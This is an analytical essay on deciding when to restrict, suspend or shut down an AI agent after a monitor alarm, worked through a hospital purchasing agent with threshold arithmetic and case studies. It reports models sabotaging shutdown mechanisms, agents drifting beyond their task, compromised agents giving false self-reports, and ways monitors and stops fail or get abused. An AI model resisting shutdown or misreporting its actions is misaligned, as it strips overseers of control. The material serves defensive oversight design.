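3. A suspension can be undone.
4. People will use the power for the purpose for which they hold it.

If any of these is false for a particular agent, its operator should investigate first or find another safeguard.

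### Harms that outrun inquiry

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's order router was ordinary software, but like the hospital's agent it automatically placed orders with outsiders who accepted them.

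A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that signalled when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. On the day, 212 customer orders set off the old function, which kept sending further orders for each of them and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

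Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. They had no instructions on when to disconnect the router, so the technology team looked for the cause while it went on trading. Averaged over the 45 minutes, each minute cost Knight more than $10 million. (This is only a rough guide, because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.)

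Knight's staff acted before they understood the fault, and they made it worse. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began to run the old function too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. Knight's case therefore supports acting early only when the action doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

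When harm happens this fast, automatic limits can reduce the need for a person with emergency powers. Knight's account had a $2 million limit that no control enforced, and if one had, nobody would have needed to make a judgment that morning. The hospital could likewise cap what its agent may send to a new account. But limits catch only what their designers foresaw. Knight's control on order prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212. Setting an automatic limit also means deciding in advance to stop before the facts are known, so whoever sets it has to weigh the same consequences.

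### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the alarm reflects a real problem, whether an attack or a fault. Let *H* be the net loss the hospital prevents by acting now instead of waiting for the inquiry, and *C* the loss from suspending a sound agent.

| | Real problem (probability *p*) | Sound agent (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend now | No further loss | *C* |
| Wait for the inquiry | *H* | No loss |

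Waiting costs *pH* on average, and suspending costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Suspending is the cheaper choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

At the hospital, *H* is the $600,000 that a compromised agent would spend during the hour it takes to check. The hospital would have to suspend a compromised agent after the check anyway, so the ordinary costs of suspending it are the same whether the hospital acts now or waits, and they cancel out. If suspending a sound agent costs $30,000, for calling in a buyer, placing urgent orders by hand and restoring the agent, the threshold is 30,000/630,000, or 4.8 per cent. If it costs $100,000, the threshold rises to 14.3 per cent.

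Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which finds the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not. That threshold depends on how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and how much it hurts one who doesn't. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), so only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. The ratio explains why, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes, clinicians may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. The hospital's *H* is twenty times its *C*, so its threshold is one in 21.

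Judges also act before the facts are settled when they grant a preliminary injunction, a court order made before the trial has decided who is right. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a dispute between a supplier and a distributor it had dropped, Posner (1986) proposed that a judge should grant one when the probability that refusing would be a mistake, multiplied by the harm of that mistake, exceeds the probability that granting would be a mistake, multiplied by its harm. This rule has the same form as the hospital's inequality. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, a concurring judge called Posner's formula "intellectually diverting", noted that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards, and repeated the criticism that the formula took away nearly all of judges' customary discretion.

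That criticism has less force at 02:10. A judge can hear both sides and weigh factors that are hard to quantify, but the technician has only a few minutes and cannot hear from anyone. A threshold that senior staff worked out in advance, without that time pressure, is likely to be better than whatever the technician would improvise. It still depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to set it, and *p* is the hardest of these to get right.

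### What an alarm is worth

Most alarms about rare events are false, even when the monitor is good. Suppose a monitor gives one verdict for each hour of an agent's work, and the agent is compromised in one hour out of every 1,000. The monitor flags 95 per cent of the compromised hours and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. Over 100,000 hours, it flags 95 of the 100 compromised hours and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. So the chance that any given alarm is real is 95 in 1,094, or 8.7 per cent.

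The hospital should suspend the agent rather than let it run for an hour, because the chance that it is unsound is above 4.8 per cent, although about eleven in twelve of the agents suspended on this basis will be sound. Over the 100,000 hours, suspending agents this way would prevent losses of $57 million and cost about $30 million in needless suspensions. The large number of needless suspensions is a reason to review them quickly, which also makes each one cheaper. If each suspension cost $100,000, the needless ones would cost about $100 million, more than the losses prevented, and the hospital would do better to wait.

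The comparison also changes with the length of the exposure window, since *H* counts only the loss that a suspension can still prevent. The table assumes that *C* doesn't shrink when the suspension takes effect late.

| Situation | *H* | *C* | Threshold | Suspend at 8.7 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension takes effect at once | $600,000 | $30,000 | 4.8% | Yes |
| 5-minute token, worst case | $550,000 | $30,000 | 5.2% | Yes |
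| 60-minute token, average case | $300,000 | $30,000 | 9.1% | No, narrowly |
| 60-minute token, worst case | $0 | $30,000 | 100% | No |
| At once, but suspension is costly | $600,000 | $100,000 | 14.3% | No |

A hospital with slow revocation thus needs stronger evidence before it acts, which seems backwards until one notices that its suspension achieves less.

Alarm fatigue is the most serious practical objection to acting before the facts are settled. The hospital would get nearly two alarms a week, almost all of them false, and the calculation assumes that someone answers each one as promptly as the first. Before the market opened on the day of its loss, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the disabled function. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted. Perez notes that people become less vigilant when they have to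 watch a process that rarely requires action, as a night technician does.

The hospital could suspend the agent automatically on every alarm, so that the technician's fatigue no longer mattered, but false alarms would still do harm. Or it could adjust the monitor, which usually produces a score that raises an alarm above a level the operator chooses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read an AI model's internal activity, gives two ways to choose that level. The operator can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many real problems as the limit allows, or it can put a value on the benefit of a correct alarm and the harm of a false one and choose the level with the greatest net benefit. The first method suits a hospital that knows how many alarms its staff will tolerate. The experiments didn't measure the harm false alarms do, so an operator has to supply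 that figure. The study also warns that a low average can hide a high rate in one group. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent overall might be 5 per cent on the pharmacy's urgent orders, where a needless suspension does the most harm.

*RESCUE* (2026), which concerns monitors for robots, computes a break-even rate of false alarms, above which stopping does worse than never intervening. For the hospital, the rate is the value of the real alarms divided by the cost of suspending sound agents:

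(0.001 × 0.95 × $600,000) / (0.999 × $30,000) = 1.9 per cent.

The monitor's 1 per cent rate is well below the break-even rate. But if a suspension costs $100,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.57 per cent, and the monitor's rate is too high.

A monitor's accuracy, which vendors tend to advertise, is not enough to decide whether to act on its warnings. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) studied monitors that restart a coding agent when it seems likely to fail. They show that a monitor with 90 per cent accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the restarted attempt succeeds. A simple example gives the same range. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed without a restart, and the monitor correctly judges 90 per cent of the attempts in each half. If restarts never work, the monitor only discards the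 5 per cent of attempts that would have succeeded but were flagged. If restarts work 80 per cent of the time, it rescues 36 per cent of attempts and loses 1 per cent. The benefit of suspending the hospital's agent also depends on what happens afterwards. If the attacker also holds a buyer's password, suspending the agent prevents much less than $600,000.

Jain and Vedam also show that an apparently precise number can rest on little data. They ran 194 attempts on 19 software problems. A restart rule seemed to raise success by 2.29 points on one model, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt, and on a second model the rule lowered success by 42.29 points. They audited 130 of the runs with a test that could return "not enough evidence", and it did so in all 103 comparisons of restarting with continuing. A hospital that has seen two or three real compromises can't estimate its own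 base rate any more reliably. With the monitor and costs above, suspension is worthwhile only if at least about one hour in 1,900 hides a compromise, and nobody could distinguish that rate from one in 1,000 using a year's records. The technician can't put off the decision for lack of evidence, because waiting is also a choice, and it costs $10,000 a minute if the agent is compromised.

There is often a quick way to get more evidence. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds in medicine. Below the lower one a doctor does nothing, above the upper one the doctor treats at once, and in between the doctor runs a test. Suppose the technician could settle the matter in five minutes by waking the buyer who knows the new account with a phone call. If the agent is compromised, ten more orders, worth $50,000, will go through during the call. At an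 8.7 per cent probability of compromise, the expected cost of calling first is about $4,300, against about $27,400 for suspending immediately. The technician should therefore call first, and should skip the call only if the probability is above 37.5 per cent (30,000/80,000). At 8.7 per cent, any check that gives a certain answer within about half an hour has a lower expected cost than immediate suspension, but the full hour's inquiry does not. Because the buyer may not pick up, the technician also needs to set a time to stop trying and suspend the agent.

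Narrower steps than a full suspension, such as blocking payments to new accounts, may cost less still.

### Whether a suspension can be undone

Restoring a suspended agent the next morning doesn't undo the harm its absence caused overnight, such as a hospital ward running out of a drug. In some systems, the stop itself causes damage. Perez describes how abruptly cutting power to a chemical plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. For an agent that controls such a system, *C* may include injuries, and the threshold has to rise accordingly.

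A more troubling objection is that outsiders can deliberately raise false alarms to get an agent suspended. A supplier who has lost the hospital's business might send the agent odd invoices until the monitor reacts. Each suspension costs the hospital $30,000 and the supplier almost nothing, and restoring the agent doesn't prevent the next attempt. Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers have also targeted industrial shutdown systems. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that targeted the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece against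 a bill in Congress, claims that compulsory kill switches for agents would threaten critical infrastructure.

Hiding the stop control is a poor defence against misuse. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. It is better to weigh each report by how reliable it is. If a malicious outsider could send a tip as easily as an honest person could, the tip should hardly move *p*, and the technician should treat it as a reason to check, not to suspend. The person ordering the stop has to prove their identity, which the stranger in Perez's case did not. The stop should also be fully reversible. If the agent in that case had only paused, its owner would have lost some time, a smaller loss than the deleted files and transferred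 privileges.

The problem remains, because false alarms also make a true alarm less credible. If outsiders doubled the hospital's false alarms to 2 per cent of sound hours, the probability that an alarm was real would be only 4.5 per cent, just below the threshold. The technician would then be right to ignore it, so the outsiders would have disabled the override, and a real attack could follow. An operator who sees a sudden rise in false alarms should therefore investigate the rise and meanwhile rely more on spending limits that need no judgment.

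### Whether people will use the power as described

Someone using an emergency power does not have to prove anything at the time, so they could use it to stop an agent for an unrelated reason. A platform could suspend a competitor's agent on "security grounds", or a manager who never liked the purchasing agent could claim to be alarmed by its behaviour the night before a budget meeting.

The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to rule out pretext. According to Perez, the US government pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. This does not establish that the order was a pretext, but without a stated finding or a settled standard, outsiders could not judge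 whether the evidence justified it. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an essay by Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

Reviewers can check a suspension against the threshold. The operator can fix *H* and *C* in advance from the agent's spending rate and the cost of past suspensions, so that the person on duty has to estimate only *p* and record the evidence for it. This leaves fewer numbers to inflate for anyone who wants to exaggerate the danger. But a threshold of 4.8 per cent is easy to meet, and when eleven suspensions in twelve are honest mistakes, a dishonest one looks much like the rest. A reviewer is more likely to detect dishonesty across many cases, for example if one manager's suspensions turn out to be groundless more often than everyone else's.

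People can also fail to use the power at all. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. In February 2026, riders in Somerville, near Boston, walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. The hospital's technician has more reasons to hesitate than those riders did, since stopping purchasing may bring complaints in the morning and leaving it alone looks like normal work. A written trigger makes it easier for the technician to act. Some laws supply one. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires those who deploy high-risk systems to suspend them if they have "reason to consider" that a risk exists.

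### A catastrophe that is very unlikely

As *H* grows, the probability needed to justify suspension shrinks towards zero. If an agent could cause a $10 billion disaster within the hour and suspending it costs $30,000, a probability of three in a million is enough. The formula is most open to abuse in such cases, because people can't reliably estimate probabilities that small, and anyone who can tell a sufficiently frightening story could have the agent suspended at will.

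Part of the remedy is to read *H* correctly, as the loss that acting now prevents, which can be far smaller than the disaster. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down a country's desalination plants. Once the plants have failed, they stay down for days even if the agent is halted, so although the harm is enormous, a stop prevents only whatever the agent would do next. Stopping may also carry a tiny chance of catastrophe, for instance if the agent is balancing a power grid. A calculation that includes remote disasters from letting the agent run must also include those from stopping it.

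When the hospital's monitor is silent, the probability of a compromise is still about 0.005 per cent (5 hidden compromises in 98,906 quiet hours). If *H* exceeded about $593 million, the threshold would fall below even that, and the hospital ought to suspend its agent on an ordinary quiet night. Nobody would run an agent on those terms, so the agent should never have held authority to do so much damage in an hour. An argument that applies equally to every hour and every agent, with or without an alarm, is an argument for taking authority away permanently, through the ordinary process. An emergency override should be based on evidence about the particular agent at that time.

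### An assistant that drifts one reasonable step at a time

One way a stop can fail, according to Perez, is that an ordinary assistant with weak supervision gradually moves beyond its task, and no single step warrants stopping it. The hospital's agent, told to prevent shortages, might order a little earlier than usual, then in larger quantities, then switch a brand. It might then split an order to keep each part below the approval threshold, add an unfamiliar supplier with quick delivery, and pay that supplier in advance. A buyer looking at any one of these steps would probably not be concerned.

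The threshold can deal with this if the operator applies it to the whole sequence of steps. Suppose an agent that has gone wrong is twice as likely as a sound one to take each step. If the odds that the agent has gone wrong start at 1 to 999, the first step raises the probability only to 0.2 per cent, but each further step doubles the odds again. The probability is 3.1 per cent after five steps and 6.0 per cent after six, so the sixth step crosses the 4.8 per cent threshold even though it looks no worse than the first.

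This arithmetic can mislead in two ways. Doubling the odds at each step is correct only if each step is independent evidence, and in a drift one step often leads to the next. An agent that has added a new supplier for good reasons may well have to pay it in advance, so counting both steps in full overstates the case against the agent. Also, any agent that works for long enough will accumulate six slightly odd steps. The monitor must also count the reassuring steps, each of which lowers the odds, or it will eventually flag every agent.

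Monitoring whole sequences seems feasible. Perez cites a test by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. An operator would still need to know such a monitor's false alarm rate before relying on it.

Whether a drift is an emergency depends on its speed. If the six steps take a month, an inquiry can keep up with the harm, and a weekly comparison of the agent's orders with its original instructions would be enough. If they take four minutes, or if the next step would be irreversible, the technician should suspend the agent as soon as the sequence crosses the threshold.

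### Evidence that the agent supplies

The record of 12 orders to an unknown account looks the same whether an attacker is steering the agent or procurement has approved a new supplier. Jain and Vedam prove a general version of this problem for restarts. Two situations can produce the same history but call for opposite decisions, so no rule based only on the history can be right in both. The technician needs other evidence, and the quickest way to get it is to ask the agent why it placed the orders.

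An agent's own account of what it did may be unreliable, so the technician should weigh it according to how often a compromised agent would give the same answer. Suppose the agent replies that procurement approved the supplier yesterday. If compromised agents would give that explanation as often as sound ones, the probability that the agent is compromised stays at 8.7 per cent. If 90 per cent of sound agents and 60 per cent of compromised ones would give it, the probability falls to 6.0 per cent, which is still high enough to justify suspension. The explanation could justify waiting only if compromised agents were little more than half as likely as sound ones to give it, and an attacker who expects the question can prepare the answer.

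An agent's warning about itself deserves similar care. If the agent reports that someone has hijacked it, suspending it is usually right because suspension does little harm and can be reversed. But an outsider who can plant text in the agent's inbox may also be able to make it report a hijacking falsely. Records the agent cannot write to are better evidence for or against a hijacking, such as the bank's record of who opened the account, the supplier's signed contract, or the procurement office's own log. Before any alarm occurs, the hospital should make sure the technician can reach at least one of these records at night without going through the agent.

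## Restricting, suspending or shutting down: choosing the smallest sufficient step

So far the technician has had to choose between suspending the purchasing agent and letting it run. Most operators could also take an intermediate step, such as requiring a person to approve certain orders or removing one permission. These steps usually cause less disruption than a full stop if the alarm is false, but they also prevent less harm if it is real. The smallest sufficient step is the least disruptive one that prevents enough harm that a larger step would not be worth the extra disruption.

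Safety frameworks increasingly assume that operators will have such a range. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build controls ranging from slowing and pausing an agent to isolating and terminating it, and that deployers set their thresholds in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, proposes a "graduated containment ladder" to replace the binary choice between allowing an agent to act and shutting it down.

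### From an extra approval to the withdrawal of a model

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who is hurt if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval for some actions | Listed actions, until a person approves them | Every action not on the list | Staff who must answer at night, and wards whose orders wait for them |
| Rate limit | Harm above the limit | Harmful orders, at a slower pace | Wards that need a lot at once |
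| Loss of one permission | Actions that need that permission | Other routes to the same result | Whoever relies on that function, such as new suppliers |
| Read-only access | Orders, payments and changes to records | Reading, and with it the risk of a leak | Staff who have to place orders by hand |
| Isolation from other agents | Messages and delegated tasks between agents | The agent's own orders, and notes it has already written | Wards whose deliveries depend on those messages |
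| Suspension | All new actions under the agent's authority | Work already sent, and sub-agents with authority of their own | Every ward that buys through the agent |
| Revocation | All new actions under that credential, for good | Work already sent, and sub-agents with authority of their own | Every ward that buys through the agent, until the issuer grants a new credential |
| Withdrawal of the model | Output from that model | Credentials, and programs that can switch to another model | Every customer of the model, most of them uninvolved |

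This ranking of the steps is approximate, since a limit of one order a day could hurt the wards more than a ten-minute suspension. None of the steps undoes what the agent has already done, so the Singapore document makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects.

Approval protects the hospital only if it comes before the action. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a standard from the University of California, Berkeley, under which an agent triggers a human check after running for a set time or making a set number of calls to other software. An agent can plan, delegate and act within a single run, so the important decisions may be over by then. A check after every 20 orders would let $100,000 leave the hospital before anyone looked. Requiring a buyer to approve the first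 payment to any new account would have held the first of the 12 orders until the buyer reviewed it.

A rate limit reduces how much an agent can lose while people investigate. At one order every ten minutes, the agent could place six orders during a one-hour inquiry, worth $30,000 instead of $600,000. The limit has to cover the value of orders as well as their number, because an attacker might need only one large order.

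Removing one permission is possible only if the operator has separated the permissions beforehand. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that an agent that checks invoices doesn't need the power to pay them or to edit suppliers' bank details. If the hospital granted a single permission to "place orders", the technician can't remove only part of it. The software must also be able to reduce an agent's permissions during a task. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a control called "Narrow", which lets the agent continue with a strict subset of its previous powers. Every point that enforces permissions must receive the change, or the agent can keep using its old permissions at any point that missed it.

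The right step also depends on the type of harm. Read-only access would stop the purchasing agent from spending money, but it would not stop an agent from leaking what it reads. For a query agent that is sending out sensitive data, TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* suggests isolating the agent and blocking further queries.

Isolation has to cover what the agent has written as well as its messages. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory systems held records that someone had revoked. In 62 runs, a first agent made an unsafe decision and noted it in a journal. A second agent, which had seen only the journal, repeated the decision in 42 of those runs when asked an ordinary operational question. Filtering what the second agent could read reduced this to 13. If the hospital isolates its agent but leaves the agent's notes in a shared file, the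 delivery agent may carry on with an attacker's plan.

Revocation adds little to suspension during the emergency, because suppliers refuse the credential either way. It can usually wait for the inquiry, unless a supplier's system recognises revocation but not suspension. How long a step lasts also depends on who can lift it. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a security design in which a user or agent can end some restrictions by passing a challenge, while only the security team can lift others, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

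Withdrawing a model hurts the most people and may still not stop the agent. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it cut off every customer to comply with an order that concerned only some of them. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its memory and tools. The harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code, and if one company's model stops responding, the harness can call another's. Withdrawal therefore works best when the danger lies in the model itself, such as when its safeguards have failed for everyone.

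### Where to intervene, and who controls the switch

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classify ways to stop an AI system by where they act. Their "intervention levels" run from the hardware and physical infrastructure the system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. An intervention owner does not have to be the company that developed or owns the AI system.

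Both narrow and broad measures are available at every level. On a network, an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, it can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Hardware measures are therefore not always more drastic than software measures. The wider a measure's effect, the more collateral damage it may cause.

Perez similarly lists six places where someone can halt an agent and describes the limits of each. If the model's provider stops it from producing output, the agent's program may still carry out instructions already received. If the operator cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another. If the operator shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere, and if the provider shuts down the model's servers, the program keeps running. Withholding chips is hard because export controls govern who may acquire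 them, not how their owners use them. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators will need. The hospital controls its agent's tools and perhaps the program's server, but would have to ask other companies to act at the other points.

The right combination of measures depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access to the model could stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend asking where the incident originates, which measure or combination will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

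At the hospital, the payments come from the purchasing agent or one of its sub-agents. The least disruptive measure is probably to hold payments to new accounts, a control that the finance department owns. The technician can check that the hold worked by looking in the payment system's own log for any payment to a new account after the hold began. At night, working out who owns the control is the step most likely to cause delay, so the hospital should keep the finance department's emergency number where the technician can find it.

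A blanket measure can be hard to defend when its targets pose different risks. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior stopped deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a court faulted this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

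### When the stop does the damage

Perez compares agents with three older technologies to show that a stop can itself be dangerous. The escalator is the easiest case, since pressing the emergency button ordinarily protects people. But engineers distinguish a "glide stop", which slows the stairs gradually, from the emergency stop, which is immediate and can throw riders off balance.

A process plant must be shut down in sequence, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Engineers design this sequence in advance, including the safe state in which the plant should end. Even when a US court orders work to stop because of imminent danger, the law requires the order to let the work cease "in a safe and orderly manner".

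The order of steps also matters when stopping the purchasing agent. If the technician disables its credential first, nobody can use that credential to cancel the lorries its transport agent has booked or release stock it has reserved. It is better to block new orders and payments first, then copy the list of unfinished work and have staff cancel or take over each item through their own accounts. Staff should do this rather than the agent because an attacker may be controlling it. The technician can disable the credential last, provided the block on new orders is holding.

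On a railway, stopping one train affects every train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules sent the guard of a stalled train at least three-quarters of a mile back along the line to lay detonators, small charges that exploded under a wheel to warn the next driver. On current trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver without stopping the train, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

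Agents that exchange messages depend on each other in a similar way. If the purchasing agent stops sending messages, the delivery agent may assume that the orders have been lost and ask the suppliers to send the goods again. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) gives the same reason for caution about abrupt shutdowns where power grids and financial systems are closely connected. People also need to know about the stop. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track after seeing little or no response.

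Stopping a system can also create danger. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec with too few hand brakes, so the train relied partly on air brakes that a running locomotive kept pressurized. Firefighters who came to put out a fire in that locomotive shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. An operator should find out in advance which safeguards depend on an agent. If the purchasing agent also warns the hospital when blood stocks run low, suspending it stops those warnings.

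### The desalination plants

Perez's desalination scenario is a hard case because the plants that lose their electricity to the misaligned agent supply most of the country's drinking water, and people have no other source during the days the plants need to recover. This dependence is realistic, since a cyanobacteria bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

Once the plants are down, no step in the table is sufficient. Suspending the agent might leave the electricity going wherever the agent last sent it, so a person or a simpler control program would have to send it back. Before the plants go down, a small restriction could be enough, such as denying the agent permission to cut the plants' supply below a set minimum. This restriction has little effect on ordinary days, but someone has to put it in place before the emergency.

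Suspending an agent on a false alarm can also cause harm. If an agent is properly allocating electricity to water pumps and nobody else can do the job, suspending it on suspicion cuts off the water. Requiring a person to approve the agent's proposals would be safer, but only if enough trained people are available to review them.

Perez therefore proposes a legal duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service while an AI system is out of action, for example by continuing to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. He finds no such duty in existing continuity law or AI legislation. Security executives quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* similarly advise companies to list the models that important processes depend on and prepare a fallback for each process. They expect the withdrawal of a model to hurt smaller companies most, because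 those companies are more likely to depend on the same few models.

A fallback also makes it reasonable to stop sooner. If the hospital's staff practised ordering by hand, and this cut the cost of a needless suspension from $30,000 to $10,000, the probability that justifies suspending the agent would fall from 4.8 to 1.6 per cent.

### Holding payments or suspending the agent

At 02:10 there is an 8.7 per cent chance that the alarm is real. The technician can suspend the agent or only hold its payments to suppliers the hospital has never paid before. Under the hold, the agent keeps buying from established suppliers, and the hospital can release the held payments in the morning if the alarm proves false. Perez recommends that the law apply the same principle to selected actions by requiring an interval between the instruction and its irreversible effect, except where the delay would be dangerous.

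Suppose the hold prevents 80 per cent of the loss, because a compromised agent could still place some harmful orders with established suppliers, and costs $5,000 if the agent is sound. Let *f* be the share of *H* that a given step prevents and *c* the cost of that step if the alarm is false, with *p* and *H* as in the threshold calculation. Compared with waiting, the step is worth on average

*pfH* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

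The hold is worth $41,700 − $4,600, or about $37,000. Full suspension prevents the whole $600,000 loss but costs $30,000 if the agent is sound, so it is worth $52,100 − $27,400, or about $25,000.

| Probability that the alarm is real | Value of the hold | Value of full suspension | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$150 | −$23,700 | Wait |
| 5% | $19,250 | $1,500 | Hold |
| 8.7% | $37,000 | $25,000 | Hold |
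| 17.2% | $78,600 | $78,600 | Equal |
| 30% | $140,500 | $159,000 | Suspend |

Suspension saves $120,000 more than the hold in a real attack and costs $25,000 more in a false alarm, so it is the better choice only if the probability of a real attack is above 17.2 per cent (25,000/145,000). TechTarget recommends disabling a financial agent that is routing transactions improperly and blocking all its access until the operator has restored the last good configuration. That is sound advice for an agent known to be misrouting money, but the hospital only suspects an attack, with a probability of 8.7 per cent.

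The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the hold prevents 80 per cent of the loss. At 8.7 per cent suspicion, the hold remains better than full suspension as long as it prevents more than about 56 per cent of the loss on average, including the times it fails. If it prevents 80 per cent when it works but takes effect only 65 per cent of the time, the average is 52 per cent, and full suspension becomes the better choice. An operator can learn how reliable the hold is only by testing it. In a survey by the software vendor Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks has an interest in such a finding, but an untested hold is unlikely to be more reliable than an untested shutdown.

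The hold may also act faster, since the hospital can enforce it in its own payment system. If suspension takes effect only when a 60-minute token expires, it prevents about $300,000 on average and has a slightly negative value at 8.7 per cent, while the hold keeps its full value.

The technician should still wake the buyer who might recognise the account. During a five-minute call, a compromised agent could spend $50,000, and the hold would prevent $40,000 of that. Placing the hold before the call is worthwhile if the five-minute delay costs less than about $3,800 when the agent is sound, and the delay probably costs almost nothing. If the buyer doesn't answer, the technician can leave the hold in place until the inquiry and need not suspend the agent, since an unanswered call is not evidence against it.

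### When a narrow step is too little

In a graded response, the technician does not have to begin with the mildest step. Trying every step in turn wastes time, and ten minutes spent on one that does nothing would let a compromised agent place another 20 orders, worth $100,000. A narrow step can also be fast. *AGENTSAFE* suggests guarantees for how quickly and reliably a control must work, for example that it must halt a medical diagnostic agent's attempt to open records without the patient's consent within 200 milliseconds in at least 99.9 per cent of cases.

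Most of the delay comes from people deciding, so taking a narrow step first greatly reduces the expected loss. If the technician left a compromised agent untouched during a 30-minute investigation, it could place 60 more orders, worth $300,000. With the hold in place from the start, the expected loss would be about $60,000.

The objection that a narrow step leaves a dangerous agent active is harder to answer. A narrow step works only if someone has correctly identified the danger, and Knight Capital's staff showed how easily people misdiagnose a fault under pressure. The hospital's hold assumes that the danger lies in new suppliers. If an attacker gets the agent to change an established supplier's bank details, the hold will not stop the payments.

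Starting with a mild restriction is riskier when the agent can look for a way round it. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. The experiments were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic scenarios the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent. Even at the lower rate, a mild first step could warn such an agent, or the attacker steering it, before the operator takes a stronger one. An operator with evidence of resistance should go directly to a control the agent cannot reach.

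The case for acting broadly is strongest when nobody knows how far an agent's access extends, because blocking one permission does little if others remain unknown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that responders to a system that has escaped control should target the infrastructure it needs to survive and operate. At this stage they must end its ability to operate freely, but they need not destroy it. Gulf News reports similar guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026, under which emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

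Transport regulators have used both narrow and broad measures. When US regulators found fault with Tesla's Autosteer feature, the company sent about two million cars a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. After crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, the US aviation regulator grounded the entire Boeing 737 MAX fleet before anyone had established the cause, though it allowed aircraft already in the air to finish their flights. The choice seems to have depended on whether a smaller measure could credibly remove the danger. Tesla's drivers could still take the wheel, whereas making the 737 MAX safe took a software change, new pilot training and recertification.

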